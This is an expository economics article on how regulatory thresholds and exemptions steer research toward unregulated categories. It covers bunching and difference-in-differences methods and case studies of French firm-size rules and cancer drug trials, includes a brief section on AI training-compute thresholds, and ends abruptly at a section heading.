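# How regulatory thresholds redirect innovation toward unregulated categories

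## What a regulatory threshold is and why it can redirect research

Many laws put a heavier burden on some products than on others. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, but it can usually sell a new vitamin pill without approval. People who plan research know this years in advance and may choose their projects accordingly. If they do, the law affects both the amount of research and the direction of innovation, meaning how research effort is divided among kinds of product. Economists have looked for this effect in medicine, cars, crops and chemicals, and the question has come up again with laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

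One of the heaviest burdens is premarket approval, a requirement that a regulator accept evidence about a product before anyone may sell it. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, trace its force to the regulator's power to make a firm run experiments before launch and to veto the launch. Many rules include a veto, but the compulsory experiments are distinctive, and they take most of the time and money. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence that a coronary stent, a small tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery, is effective as well as safe, which often requires a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found that published trials of FDA-approved stents had 1,313 patients on average, and they cite an industry estimate that trials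 of devices in this class cost $1.6 million a month.

### Lines, exemptions and notches

A regulatory threshold is a line, numerical or by category, above which a product faces a heavier legal burden. For example, drone owners in the United States must register their drones with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA's *How to Register Your Drone* lists one exception, for drones under 250 grams that are flown only for recreation. In October 2019, the manufacturer DJI released a drone weighing 249 grams. According to Murison (2019), in *DJI's Mavic Mini is So Small You Don't Have to Register It*, DJI deliberately designed it to fit under the registration weight.

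A category line separates kinds of things rather than setting a numerical limit. Many US states, for example, tax restaurant meals but not groceries. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, points out that this distinction causes trouble when a supermarket puts in a salad bar with tables and napkins nearby. Somebody has to judge whether the food is a restaurant meal or groceries, and that leaves more room for argument than a measurement does.

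An exemption is a provision that releases some products or firms from a rule that would otherwise cover them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of US employers with ten or fewer workers, who need not keep certain logs of workplace injuries. Every exemption needs a boundary to determine who qualifies, and the exemption is the relief given on one side of it. An exempt category is a class of products that escapes the heavier burden or faces a lighter one. An exemption can also depend on more than one condition. In the European Union, the owner of a 249-gram DJI Mini must register despite the drone's low weight, because it carries a camera and does not count as a toy, as the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?*

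A threshold matters to a designer because crossing it, even through a small change to a product, causes a jump in the product's burden. Economists call such a point a notch. Slemrod gives the example of Jerusalem's property tax in 2010. In one zone the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for anything larger, and the higher rate applied to the whole floor. Crossing 120 square metres therefore added 1,682 shekels to the bill. Slemrod also reports, strictly as anecdote, that some people bought two smaller flats side by side and knocked down the wall. Notches are also useful to researchers, who can look for bunching, an unusual concentration of products on the favourable side.

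### A firm choosing between two projects

The simplest account of how a line reaches back into research has a firm pick whichever project has the highest expected value. Let R be what a product is worth on the day it can go on sale, after ordinary development costs. Let p be the chance of approval, T the years of delay, r the yearly discount rate and C the cost of getting approval, which the firm pays at the start. The project's value today is then

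V = pR / (1 + r)^T − C

For an exempt product there is no delay, no approval cost and no risk of refusal, so V is simply R.

Suppose a firm must choose between two projects. Project A is worth 100 but needs approval, which is certain but takes three years and costs 30. Project B is worth 60 and falls in an exempt category. At a 10% discount rate, the three-year delay reduces A's value to about 75, and subtracting the approval cost leaves about 45. The firm therefore picks B, but it would have picked A without the rule.

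Neither the delay nor the cost alone would have been enough to redirect the research. A would still be worth 75 with only the delay and 70 with only the cost, both more than the alternative's 60. A risk of rejection lowers A's value further, to 30 if the chance is one in five.

The outcome also depends heavily on B. If the best exempt project were worth 40, the firm would take A through approval. If instead A were worth only 35 and the firm had no exempt project to turn to, approval would push A's value slightly below zero. The firm would then drop A, and the research would be lost rather than redirected. The burden alone therefore can't show whether a firm will seek approval, switch to an exempt project, or abandon the research.

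This reasoning holds only if A and B compete for the same money or people. A firm that could fund both would do so, since both are worth more than nothing, and the rule would redirect no research. How often firms must choose between them is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a start-up with one laboratory and a large drug company.

### What firms do about a line

Faced with a threshold, a firm has roughly six options:

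- comply, and take the product through approval;
- abandon the project and put nothing in its place;
- redesign the product so that it fits under the line;
- switch to a project in an exempt category;
- relabel, which means moving the product into a lighter category without a real change in its design or in the research behind it;
- launch first in another country, where approval is quicker or the rule does not exist.

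Switching is the clear case of redirection, meaning research that moves to another category because of a rule. Abandonment reduces total research and the burdened category's share of it, but no new work starts in other categories. Relabelling changes the statistics but not the research, so relabelled and redirected products look the same in a count of products by category. A launch abroad changes who gets a product first, and affects research only if designers aim at the foreign rule from the outset.

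Redesign is harder to classify. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) gives examples of products designed around tax boundaries. US manufacturers made arrows 17.9 inches long because an excise tax began at 18 inches. Indonesia's low tax on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more than panel trucks, panel trucks with windows and upholstered seats soon went on sale. The paper's theory treats these designs as repackaging of features that manufacturers already knew how to combine, and it does not cover inventions that make new combinations possible.

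Shortening an arrow by a tenth of an inch takes almost no research, but fitting a competitive camera into a 249-gram drone presumably took some. If engineers spend years making drones lighter when they could have been making them fly longer, the direction of their research has changed even though they still make drones. But customers may have wanted small drones anyway, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from making that estimate.

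A regulatory threshold can also change the kind of research a firm does within its own field. Some French labour regulations apply only to firms with at least fifty employees, so growing past that size is expensive. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) fitted a model to data on French firms and estimated that the regulations reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was confined to incremental work, because a modest improvement may not repay the cost of growing past fifty employees, while a breakthrough still can. Firms that did innovate therefore tended to aim for breakthroughs. This threshold applies to firms rather than products, but it shows that a rule can change the kind of innovation as well as reduce the amount.

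### When redirection does harm

Whether a move into an exempt category is a bad outcome depends on how closely the threshold tracks risk and how risky the exempt alternative is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. Lawmakers also have to base the threshold on a measurable proxy for risk.

Sometimes the stand-in tracks the danger well. A lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone, so a designer who cuts weight to avoid registration also makes the drone safer. Policymakers may welcome this kind of redirection or even intend it. In the arrow example, the shift is nearly harmless because the treasury loses some tax and archers get slightly shorter arrows. Redirection is harmful when the exempt project B is about as dangerous as project A, because the public then gets an untested product in place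 of a more valuable one.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, analyzes the matching problem for small firms that escape regulation because of their size. Kaplow cites research by Becker and Henderson which suggests that production in the United States shifted to new small plants, where inspections were rare, and that the shift contributed to worse air. In theory, though, a firm that shrinks to become exempt can either raise or lower total harm, because exempt output does more harm per unit but the firm produces less, and regulated output usually does some harm too. Say a firm makes 100 regulated units that each do 1 unit of harm. If it drops to 40 exempt units that each do 2, total harm falls from 100 to 80. If it drops only to 60, harm rises to 120. A full accounting would also include the value of the lost output and the saving in compliance costs. The firm ignores the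 harm when it decides, and Kaplow shows that its incentive to shrink below the threshold can be too weak as well as too strong. Kaplow models how much firms produce, not what they invent, but the logic seems to carry over to research, so research leaving a regulated category is not by itself evidence of damage.

### Approval as a source of demand

Carpenter and colleagues argue that approval has benefits as well as the burdens described so far. In their model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows a product's quality for certain, though the firm has a better idea of it. The firm can pay for up to two experiments, whose results both sides see, and then submit the product or withdraw it. Because the regulator has a higher standard than the firm and the firm has no other way into the market, the firm experiments more than it would have chosen to. Buyers therefore face less uncertainty about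 the quality of the products they end up with, and they switch sooner to better ones, even if they are not risk-averse.

In the earlier example, if the proof of quality that comes with approval raised A's value by 20%, from 100 to 120, A would be worth just over 60 after delay and costs. The firm would then narrowly choose A over B, and the threshold would no longer redirect its research.

The stent market provides evidence for the mechanism. European regulators ask only for proof of safety, so European hospitals could already buy stents that were still in trials for American approval. Grennan and Town compared these with stents that no one was testing for the US market. Use of the stents in US trials rose and became steadier as the trials went on, while use of the other stents did neither. Stents in US trials looked better from the start, but doctors were similarly uncertain about both groups,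 so learning from the trials is the most likely explanation. Grennan and Town also estimate that the amount of testing in the US was statistically indistinguishable from the amount that would maximise total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and sellers.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Cardiologists follow trial results closely, unlike most buyers of most things. Carpenter and colleagues concede that the effect disappears if the public distrusts the regulator, and that their model leaves out some of the costs of approval. The model also relies on buyers losing something when they give up on a product; if they can try products and drop them without loss, uncertainty can be a reason to experiment. Their theory is about consumption, so concluding that stronger demand leads to more research takes a further, though natural, step. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, considers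 intensive review compelling for high-risk, groundbreaking products but finds its value less obvious for mature ones, where most innovation is incremental.

### The terms of AI rules

Most regulatory thresholds for AI are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10^25. Exceeding either threshold brought extra duties but no requirement for premarket approval, although *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider an approval regime for the most advanced models.

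A common rule of thumb, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses, is that training compute equals six times the number of active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses on each step) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). By this rule, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the EU threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

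The remaining terms describe ways to improve a model without a bigger main training run. Post-training is further training after that run, which shapes a model's behaviour or improves its skills. Distillation trains a smaller or cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student's training run can be small even if the teacher's was very large. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to produce its answers, for instance when it works through a problem in many steps before replying, and a count of training compute does not include it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute.

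## How researchers measure a change in the direction of innovation

Researchers cannot directly count the projects that a rule prevents, because they leave almost no record. A firm that drops a project because approval would cost too much files no patent, starts no trial and sells no product. Researchers instead estimate what firms would have developed without the rule. Some base the estimate on products further from the regulatory threshold, which the rule should not affect, and others use similar products that the rule does not cover.

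### What to count

Researchers also need a measure of innovation, and the usual ones record research at different stages.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that someone thought worth protecting | Secret or unpatented work, and differences in value |
| Citations | How often later patents refer to an invention | The worth of recent inventions, which have had little time to collect citations |
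| Trial starts | Decisions to test a product on people | Laboratory work, and products that need no trial |
| Product submissions | Products that firms bring to a regulator | Exempt products, and projects that firms dropped earlier |
| Sales | What buyers chose | Failed research, and the separate effects of price and marketing |

Trial starts and submissions can show research leaving a regulated category but not where it went, because exempt products often need neither. Patents exist on both sides of most regulatory thresholds, but few firms have any. Aghion and colleagues, whose study of French firms appears below, found that only about 2% of the firms in their data filed a patent over 14 years. When they added firms outside manufacturing to their main test, the effect shrank by about 40%, which they attributed to patents being a noisier measure outside manufacturing. They also rated patents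 by later citations and by how unusual the text was, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.1. A finding that research has become more radical may therefore depend on which rating is used.

A change in the direction of innovation is a change in each category's share of it, but researchers also need the number of projects in each category to tell whether firms redirected projects or abandoned them. Suppose firms run 60 projects in a regulated category and 40 in an exempt one, and a rule then leads them to abandon 20 of the regulated projects. The exempt share rises from 40% to 50%, even though no project has moved to the exempt category.

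### Counting products beside a line

Where a rule has a numerical line, the products near it provide some evidence. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, describe the pattern a notch should create, with too many observations on the favourable side and too few on the other. The bunching estimator puts a number on this. Researchers sort products into narrow bins, count each bin, and estimate what each would have held without the rule. The excess mass is the sum of the differences over a window of bins beside the line, on the favourable side:

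excess = Σ (observed count − expected count)

Researchers calculate the shortfall on the burdened side by subtracting observed counts from expected counts and adding up the differences. If a hypothetical rule burdened devices heavier than 500 grams, they would add up the differences for devices above that weight.

| Weight (grams) | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440–460 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
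| 460–480 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| 480–500 | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| 500–520 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 520–540 | 100 | 60 | −40 |

There are 100 more devices than expected below the threshold and 100 fewer above it. The simplest explanation is that 100 devices that would have been recorded at 500 to 540 grams were instead recorded below the threshold. We can't tell from the count whether engineers redesigned them or someone weighed them without the battery.

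If the shortfall had been 150, 50 devices would be missing, either because firms abandoned them or because they moved out of the data. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found a similar gap among American charities, which could file a simpler tax form if their receipts stayed under $100,000. The shortfall above that line was nearly 70% larger than the excess below it. By following individual charities from year to year, Marx estimated that 2.6% of those that would have landed just above the line kept their reported receipts below it, while 8% disappeared from the records, most likely because they filed late or not at all.

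The weak point of this method is its estimate of how many products would fall in each bin without the rule. The standard approach, as Marx describes it, fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold and extends it across the bins near it. This assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the rule, which may be false if the threshold is a round number that designers like anyway. It also assumes that the rule affects only products near the threshold. Marx shows how this second assumption can fail when a threshold stays in place for years. Charities that had once approached the $100,000 threshold were still about two percentage points less likely to be above it ten years later, so the distortion had spread to charities that would by then have been much larger.

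The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In the example, the three bins below the line hold 400 devices. If the right expectation were 120 per bin instead of 100, the excess would drop from 100 to 40. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, found this kind of sensitivity in a well-known estimate of how strongly self-employed married Americans adjust their reported income to tax rates. The original method gave 0.77, while a model with weaker assumptions gave 0.55. That case involved a kink, a point where the tax rate changes but the bill does not jump. Notches are easier to work with because they leave an emptied range above the line, whose width shows how far people were willing to move.

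Small samples also make bunching hard to distinguish from chance. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, links the method's recent popularity to the growing supply of administrative data, and Marx's charity example has more than 260,000 observations. With 300 devices expected below the line, chance alone would typically move the total by about 17 (the square root of 300), so an excess of 100 is hard to attribute to chance. In a smaller market with four devices per bin, the same pattern gives 16 devices where 12 were expected, and chance would produce a total at least that high about one time in six. The curve would also be estimated from only a handful of devices.

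*Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang 2026) shows that the usual margins of error are unreliable in such cases. Huang models kinks, but the problem is general. If a small sample contains nobody who moved, the standard formula gives an effect of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even when the true effect is positive. More data would fix that, but it wouldn't remove the doubt about the counterfactual curve, because different curves combined with different responses can produce identical observations. Both problems apply to the public record of large AI training runs, which is short.

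### Comparing changes before and after a rule

Many rules divide products by category, and without a numerical scale researchers cannot look for bunching. If the rule changed on a known date, as when a regulator moves a type of medical device into another class, they can use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

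Suppose firms start 100 projects a year in class A and 100 in class B. A new rule burdens only class A. Afterwards firms start 80 projects in A and 110 in B. The estimate is

(80 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −30

Comparing A before and after the rule would give a loss of only 20. The estimate of 30 assumes that A would have grown by 10 without the rule, as B did. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't check it directly because they can't observe how A would have changed without the rule.

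Researchers can check whether A and B moved together in earlier years. They usually run a statistical test for different earlier trends and go ahead if it finds none, according to *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018). But *An Effective Treatment Approach to Difference-in-Differences with General Treatment Patterns* (2022) warns that such tests often miss real differences, and that passing one is necessary but not sufficient. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes that researchers instead be required to produce evidence that any earlier difference was negligible. The paper applies this stricter test to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, and concludes that the effects estimated there might only reflect different trends.

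Redirection creates a further problem, because research that leaves A may well move to B. Suppose neither class would have grown without the rule, and B's 10 extra projects all came from A. Then A lost 20 projects, but difference-in-differences gives a loss of 30, because it counts the 10 that moved once as a loss to A and again as growth that A supposedly missed. The four numbers would be the same if A would have grown by 10 without the rule, as B did, so they can't show which explanation is right. Earlier trends can't show this either, since A and B may have moved together perfectly until the rule sent projects from one to the other. *Three's a crowd* (2026) makes this point about spillovers in general.

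One remedy is to add a third group, far enough from A that nobody would switch into it. If projects in a distant class C stayed at 100, B's growth looks like redirection. If C also rose to 110, B was probably growing for other reasons. It is hard to decide how distant C must be. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) explains that excluding too many groups as possibly affected loses good comparisons, while excluding too few biases the answer. Studies of new factories can leave out the neighbouring counties. In studies of innovation, the equivalent is the fields that the same scientists could work in, which are also the fields most likely to have shared A's earlier trend.

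### French firms at fifty employees

Aghion and colleagues tested the effect of a 50-employee threshold on innovation in more than one way. At 50 employees, a firm's new duties include setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. They matched patent records with tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms, all of which had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data.

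The model treats the duties as a tax on the profits of every firm at or above the threshold. Successful innovation makes a firm grow. Growth brings no new duties for a firm of 20 people, but it can make all the profits of a firm of 49 subject to the tax. The model therefore predicts that innovation will dip just below the threshold. Above the threshold, it predicts that innovation will rise less steeply with firm size than it does below, because the tax takes part of the reward.

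Both patterns appear in the data. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, falls suddenly just below 50 employees, and then rises again, but less steeply. The slope might flatten among larger firms for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the economists looked at data from Britain and the United States, where no comparable duties begin at 50 employees. They did not find the same flattening there.

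But firms of different sizes differ in many ways, so the economists also tested how firms react to new demand. For each exporter, they measured growth in foreign imports of its products, excluding imports from France so that the firm's own success would not affect the measure. Among some 20,000 manufacturing exporters, a 10% larger market led on average to about 1.1% more patents two years later. The response was much weaker in firms with 45 to 49 employees, even when the economists allowed each firm its own trend. The method resembles difference-in-differences because it compares firms that face similar changes in demand, and only those just below the threshold have a special reason to hold back.

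They used the two slopes to estimate the effect on total national innovation. The slope above the line was 0.949 times the slope below it. In the model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where τ is the implicit tax and η describes how fast research costs rise as a firm does more research. Earlier studies suggest an η of 1.5, which makes the exponent 2 and τ about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size leaves total innovation 5.7% below its level without the regulations (5.4% in the 2021 working paper). About four-fifths of the loss comes from less innovation in firms of a given size, and very little from firms staying small.

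The estimated 5.7% loss is much less certain than the dip. The difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error, and when the economists picked new slopes at random within their margins of error, the middle half of the resulting losses ranged from about 1% to 10.5%. Changing η to 2 would reduce the estimated loss to 2.9%. For exporting manufacturers alone, the estimated loss is about 15%, and calculating it from the slopes or from the responses to demand gives nearly the same result.

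Aghion and colleagues split the patents into two groups to find that the loss falls on incremental work. They classed a patent as radical if it was among the 10% most cited in its field and year, and as incremental otherwise. The dip below 50 employees is clear for incremental patents but barely visible for radical ones, and the weaker response to demand appears only in the less cited patents. Sorting patents by the novelty of their text gives similar results, even though the two measures overlap little. When the model allows for both kinds of innovation, the total loss falls slightly, to 5.3%. Radical patents are rare by definition, though, and the estimate for them is imprecise, so the regulations may have some effect on them that the data can't detect. A study of multinational firms by Griffith and Macartney, which Aghion and colleagues cite, found the reverse across countries, with strict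 employment protection associated with less radical innovation but no less incremental innovation.

A smaller result in the same study is closer to evidence of redirection. When demand rose, firms near the 50-worker threshold patented less in other technologies and more in automation, which lets a firm produce more without hiring its fiftieth worker.

The main challenge concerns the employee counts, which come from firms' own tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt firm sizes from payroll records and found that the spike at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms reporting too few workers jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on. This relabelling seems to have helped firms avoid works councils, which became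 common where the declared number passed 49. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) add that firms declaring 49 employees went on to grow about as much as firms declaring slightly more. They conclude that the threshold may do little to limit firms' growth.

Aghion and colleagues reply that the payroll data also contain errors, and that their national estimate does not depend on the suspect group because it compares firms with fewer than 45 employees with firms above 50. That is a fair defence of the 5.7%, but the dip and the weak response to demand do come from firms that reported just under 50 employees. Misreporting alone would not obviously produce the weak response, since a firm that is larger than it reports should react more to new demand. Still, firms that hide workers may also be less inventive for other reasons,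 and a firm that can avoid the duties by misreporting has less reason to avoid growth.

### Four tests for redirection

Timing is the easiest thing to check. Firms can redirect their research as soon as they expect a rule, which may be well before it takes effect, but a new research programme usually takes years to show results, while relabelling a product can take weeks. If an exempt category fills up within a month of a rule appearing, it probably contains old products under new names. If the category was already growing at the same rate before anyone proposed the rule, the rule probably doesn't explain the growth.

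Researchers can also look at where the change occurs. If firms are responding to a numerical threshold, the change should be concentrated near it and should move if lawmakers move the threshold. The weights of Japanese cars and the compute used to train AI models both allow this check. When a rule exempts a category of products, growth should come mainly in exempt products that the same firms could plausibly make instead of the regulated ones.

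Redirection also requires a matching fall in the number of projects in the regulated category. Both categories may expand in a growing field, so researchers have to compare each category's number of projects with the number it would have had without the rule. A fall in the regulated category with no gain elsewhere suggests that projects were abandoned. If the unregulated category gains projects but the regulated one does not lose any, that suggests the additional projects are new work rather than work displaced by the rule.

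Innovation may still have shifted toward an exempt field for reasons other than the rule. A discovery may have opened up the field, buyers may have come to prefer its products, or development may have become cheaper. Any of these should usually produce the same shift in countries that never adopted the rule, so foreign data are a useful comparison. But firms often design one product for the whole world, so a rule in a large market can cause the same shift abroad.

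## Comparing diseases: trial length and cancer research

A rule that applies to every product in a field may delay some much longer than others. The FDA has usually wanted evidence that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, and that evidence takes longest to collect from patients who would survive many years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined whether this leads companies to neglect early-stage cancer and prevention. In the previous five years, the FDA had approved eight drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced disease. It had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

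### How a long trial uses up a patent

A trial that measures survival has to run until enough patients have died to reveal a difference between those who got the drug and those who didn't. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One enrolled men with metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body and has a five-year survival rate of about 20%. The median follow-up was 12.8 months, the drug added 3.9 months of life, and the trial took three years. The other enrolled men with localized cancer, which has not spread and has a five-year survival rate of about 80%. Its median follow-up was 9.1 years, and it took 18 years. A biotechnology company paid for the three-year trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

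The commercialization lag is the time between inventing a product and being able to sell it. A long lag uses up a drug's patent, which in the US lasts 20 years from filing. Firms file early because a competitor may file first, or the trial may disclose the drug publicly and make it unpatentable. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, looked at 364 drugs and found that trials began on average 26 months after the first patent filing. On that schedule, an 18-year trial would end just after the patent did.

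In Budish and colleagues' model, a firm earns profits only while its patent lasts, because generic copies arrive as soon as it expires. What matters to the firm is how many years of protected sales it can expect, with later years counting for less:

M = (d^L − d^20) / (1 − d)

Here L is the commercialization lag in years, and d is the weight the firm gives to each year relative to the year before. Interest and the risk that a better drug comes along make d less than 1. M is the sum d^L + d^(L+1) + ... + d^19, or zero if the lag is 20 years or more. The firm develops the drug if M, multiplied by the chance of success and the yearly profit, at least covers the cost of getting it to market. Patients keep benefiting after the patent expires, so the value to society has no end date and equals d^L / (1 − d).

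The table gives these values for a drug that is certain to succeed. Society and the ordinary firm both have a d of 0.9. The impatient firm, whose managers care too much about near-term results, has a d of 0.85.

| Years from patent filing to sale | Society | Ordinary firm | Impatient firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Delay also reduces a project's value to society, so a public planner would favour quick projects too. But lengthening the lag from 5 years to 12 removes about half of the value to society, two-thirds of the value to the ordinary firm and three-quarters of the value to the impatient one. Firms therefore favour quick projects more than they should.

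US law reduces the effect. It restores half a year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years, and gives a new molecule five years of separate FDA protection starting at approval. A firm therefore has some protection even after a 20-year lag. A firm can also take out several patents on one drug, which the model doesn't include. Durvasula and Ouellette checked whether drugs with longer lags had more patents to make up for the lost time, and found no statistically detectable link.

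### Trials by stage of cancer

Budish and colleagues tracked where research went using cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 in the National Cancer Institute's registry, which lists the kinds of patients who may enrol in each trial. They matched the trials to survival records for 80 types of cancer, most of them split into three stages.

| Target of the trial | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
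| Recurrent cancer (has come back) | Poor, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional cancer (has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized cancer | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | About 500 |

The prevention figure is approximate because the paper reports 523 trials in its chart but fewer than 500 in its text. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The relationship held when the economists adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost, and when they compared stages of the same cancer. However, the number of trials is only a rough guide to spending because small and large trials count equally.

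Trials also show which uses a firm wants approved for a drug, but it may expect most of its sales to come from other uses. Gupta and Kao (2024) found that when a drug could treat several diseases, firms sought approval for those with smaller markets to lower the cost of regulation, then relied on doctors to prescribe it for unapproved uses. If firms do the same with stages of cancer, part of the tilt toward late-stage trials reflects how they bring drugs to market rather than which drugs they invent.

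The pattern could have other causes too. Early-stage cancer may be scientifically harder to treat, or dying patients may be willing to pay more.

### Blood cancers and surrogate endpoints

If harder science or weaker demand explained the shortage of early-stage trials, the way the FDA measures success shouldn't matter. For some cancers the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about but is available sooner. In leukaemia and lymphoma, it has accepted blood cell counts and related bone marrow measures. Budish and colleagues found that, in a sample of 39 approvals between 1990 and 2002, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

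Blood cancers had 112% more public and private trials combined than other cancers with the same survival rate. Adjusting for years of life lost reduces the gap to about 59%. Cancers with higher survival rates generally had fewer trials, but this pattern disappeared among blood cancers, where trials if anything increased with survival. Cutting the commercialization lag by a year would raise research by an estimated 7 to 23%.

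The deadliest blood cancers had about as many trials as the deadliest cancers of other kinds. The model predicts this, because a surrogate endpoint saves little time when patients die quickly. The result is also evidence against the idea that blood cancers are simply easier to study, since that should have led to extra trials for the deadliest ones too.

This check doesn't rule out one alternative explanation, that quick measurements help scientists learn, whatever the regulator accepts. Sidney Farber, who discovered chemotherapy in 1948, chose to work on leukaemia partly because white blood cell counts showed whether a drug was working. Quick measurements probably help most in diseases that patients survive for years. The comparison can't separate this benefit from the benefit of quicker approval, because diseases with good surrogates have both.

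### Who pays for long trials

Even if long trials discourage research, firms might be cutting back by the right amount, because slow projects are worth less to everyone. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones, whose funders have less reason to worry about patents. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials, and private trials fell by a further 4.4%. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years were public.

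The registry names a funder for only about half of the trials, and probably more often for public ones. The missing names would bias the comparison only if the share missing varied with patients' survival. The size of the gap between public and private research is harder to interpret. It overstates how far firms depart from the best mix of research if public funders deliberately take on projects that firms avoid. But it understates that departure if many public trials test new uses for drugs that firms have already developed, because public research then partly follows the private pattern.

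Cancer prevention fits the same account. By the time of the study, the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Four relied on surrogate endpoints, including the cervical cancer vaccines, whose makers only had to show that they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two, the breast cancer drug tamoxifen and the bladder cancer treatment BCG, relied mainly on publicly funded trials.

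### A shift toward faster approval

Firms favour drugs for late-stage cancer because they can satisfy the regulator sooner. This shifts research within a regulated field rather than into an exempt category, since drugs for early-stage and late-stage cancer both need premarket approval.

It is also unclear how much research firms redirected and how much they abandoned. In the model, firms judge each project separately, so a long trial eliminates an early-stage project without creating a late-stage one. The blood cancer results are loosely consistent with this. If surrogates had drawn research away from the deadliest blood cancers, those cancers should have had fewer trials than comparable ones, but the estimated difference is close to zero. However, the margin of error runs from roughly a third fewer trials to a third more, and the extra money could have come from other diseases.

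Later work has tested parts of the mechanism. *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019) studied drugs whose European patents were legally challenged during development. A firm that loses its patent still has data exclusivity, a fixed period after approval when makers of generics cannot rely on its trial results, but its total protection may be shorter. Because firms may defend patents on promising drugs harder, the study used chance variation in whether the examiner who had granted the patent took part in the hearing. Losing a year of expected exclusivity lowered the likelihood of approval by about 3.5%, against a base rate of 30.5%. Firms with many other drugs in development reacted most. That suggests redirection, although we can't tell from a cancelled project where the money went.

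*Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of a switch. It followed drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014 and recorded when firms won approval to sell them for additional diseases. These new uses nearly stopped once cheap generics could enter, because doctors could then prescribe the generic for the new use and the firm would earn nothing. At the same point, firms invested substantially more in pills that combined the drug with another, which the FDA treats as new products with their own protection. Drugs with shorter trials, and therefore more years of exclusivity, also gained more new uses. However, firms were responding to the loss of protection from competitors, not to a regulatory burden.

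Both studies suggest that the length of protection matters, but neither shows how much of the cancer pattern comes from patents rather than corporate impatience. An early draft, *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013), considered only patents. The published version includes both causes but leaves their relative importance open. The split matters for policy because starting patent terms at approval would fix the patent problem but not corporate impatience. Subsidies for slow research would help with either cause.

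The 2015 study can't isolate the effect of the approval requirement either, because every drug in it needed approval. Without the requirement, a firm could sell a drug for early-stage cancer while it was still gathering evidence. Some of the delay would remain, because doctors and insurers would presumably still want to know whether the drug worked, and that takes years to find out. The blood cancer comparison shows what may happen when a regulator accepts quicker evidence, which is a smaller change than dropping the requirement for evidence.

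### How many years of life are at stake

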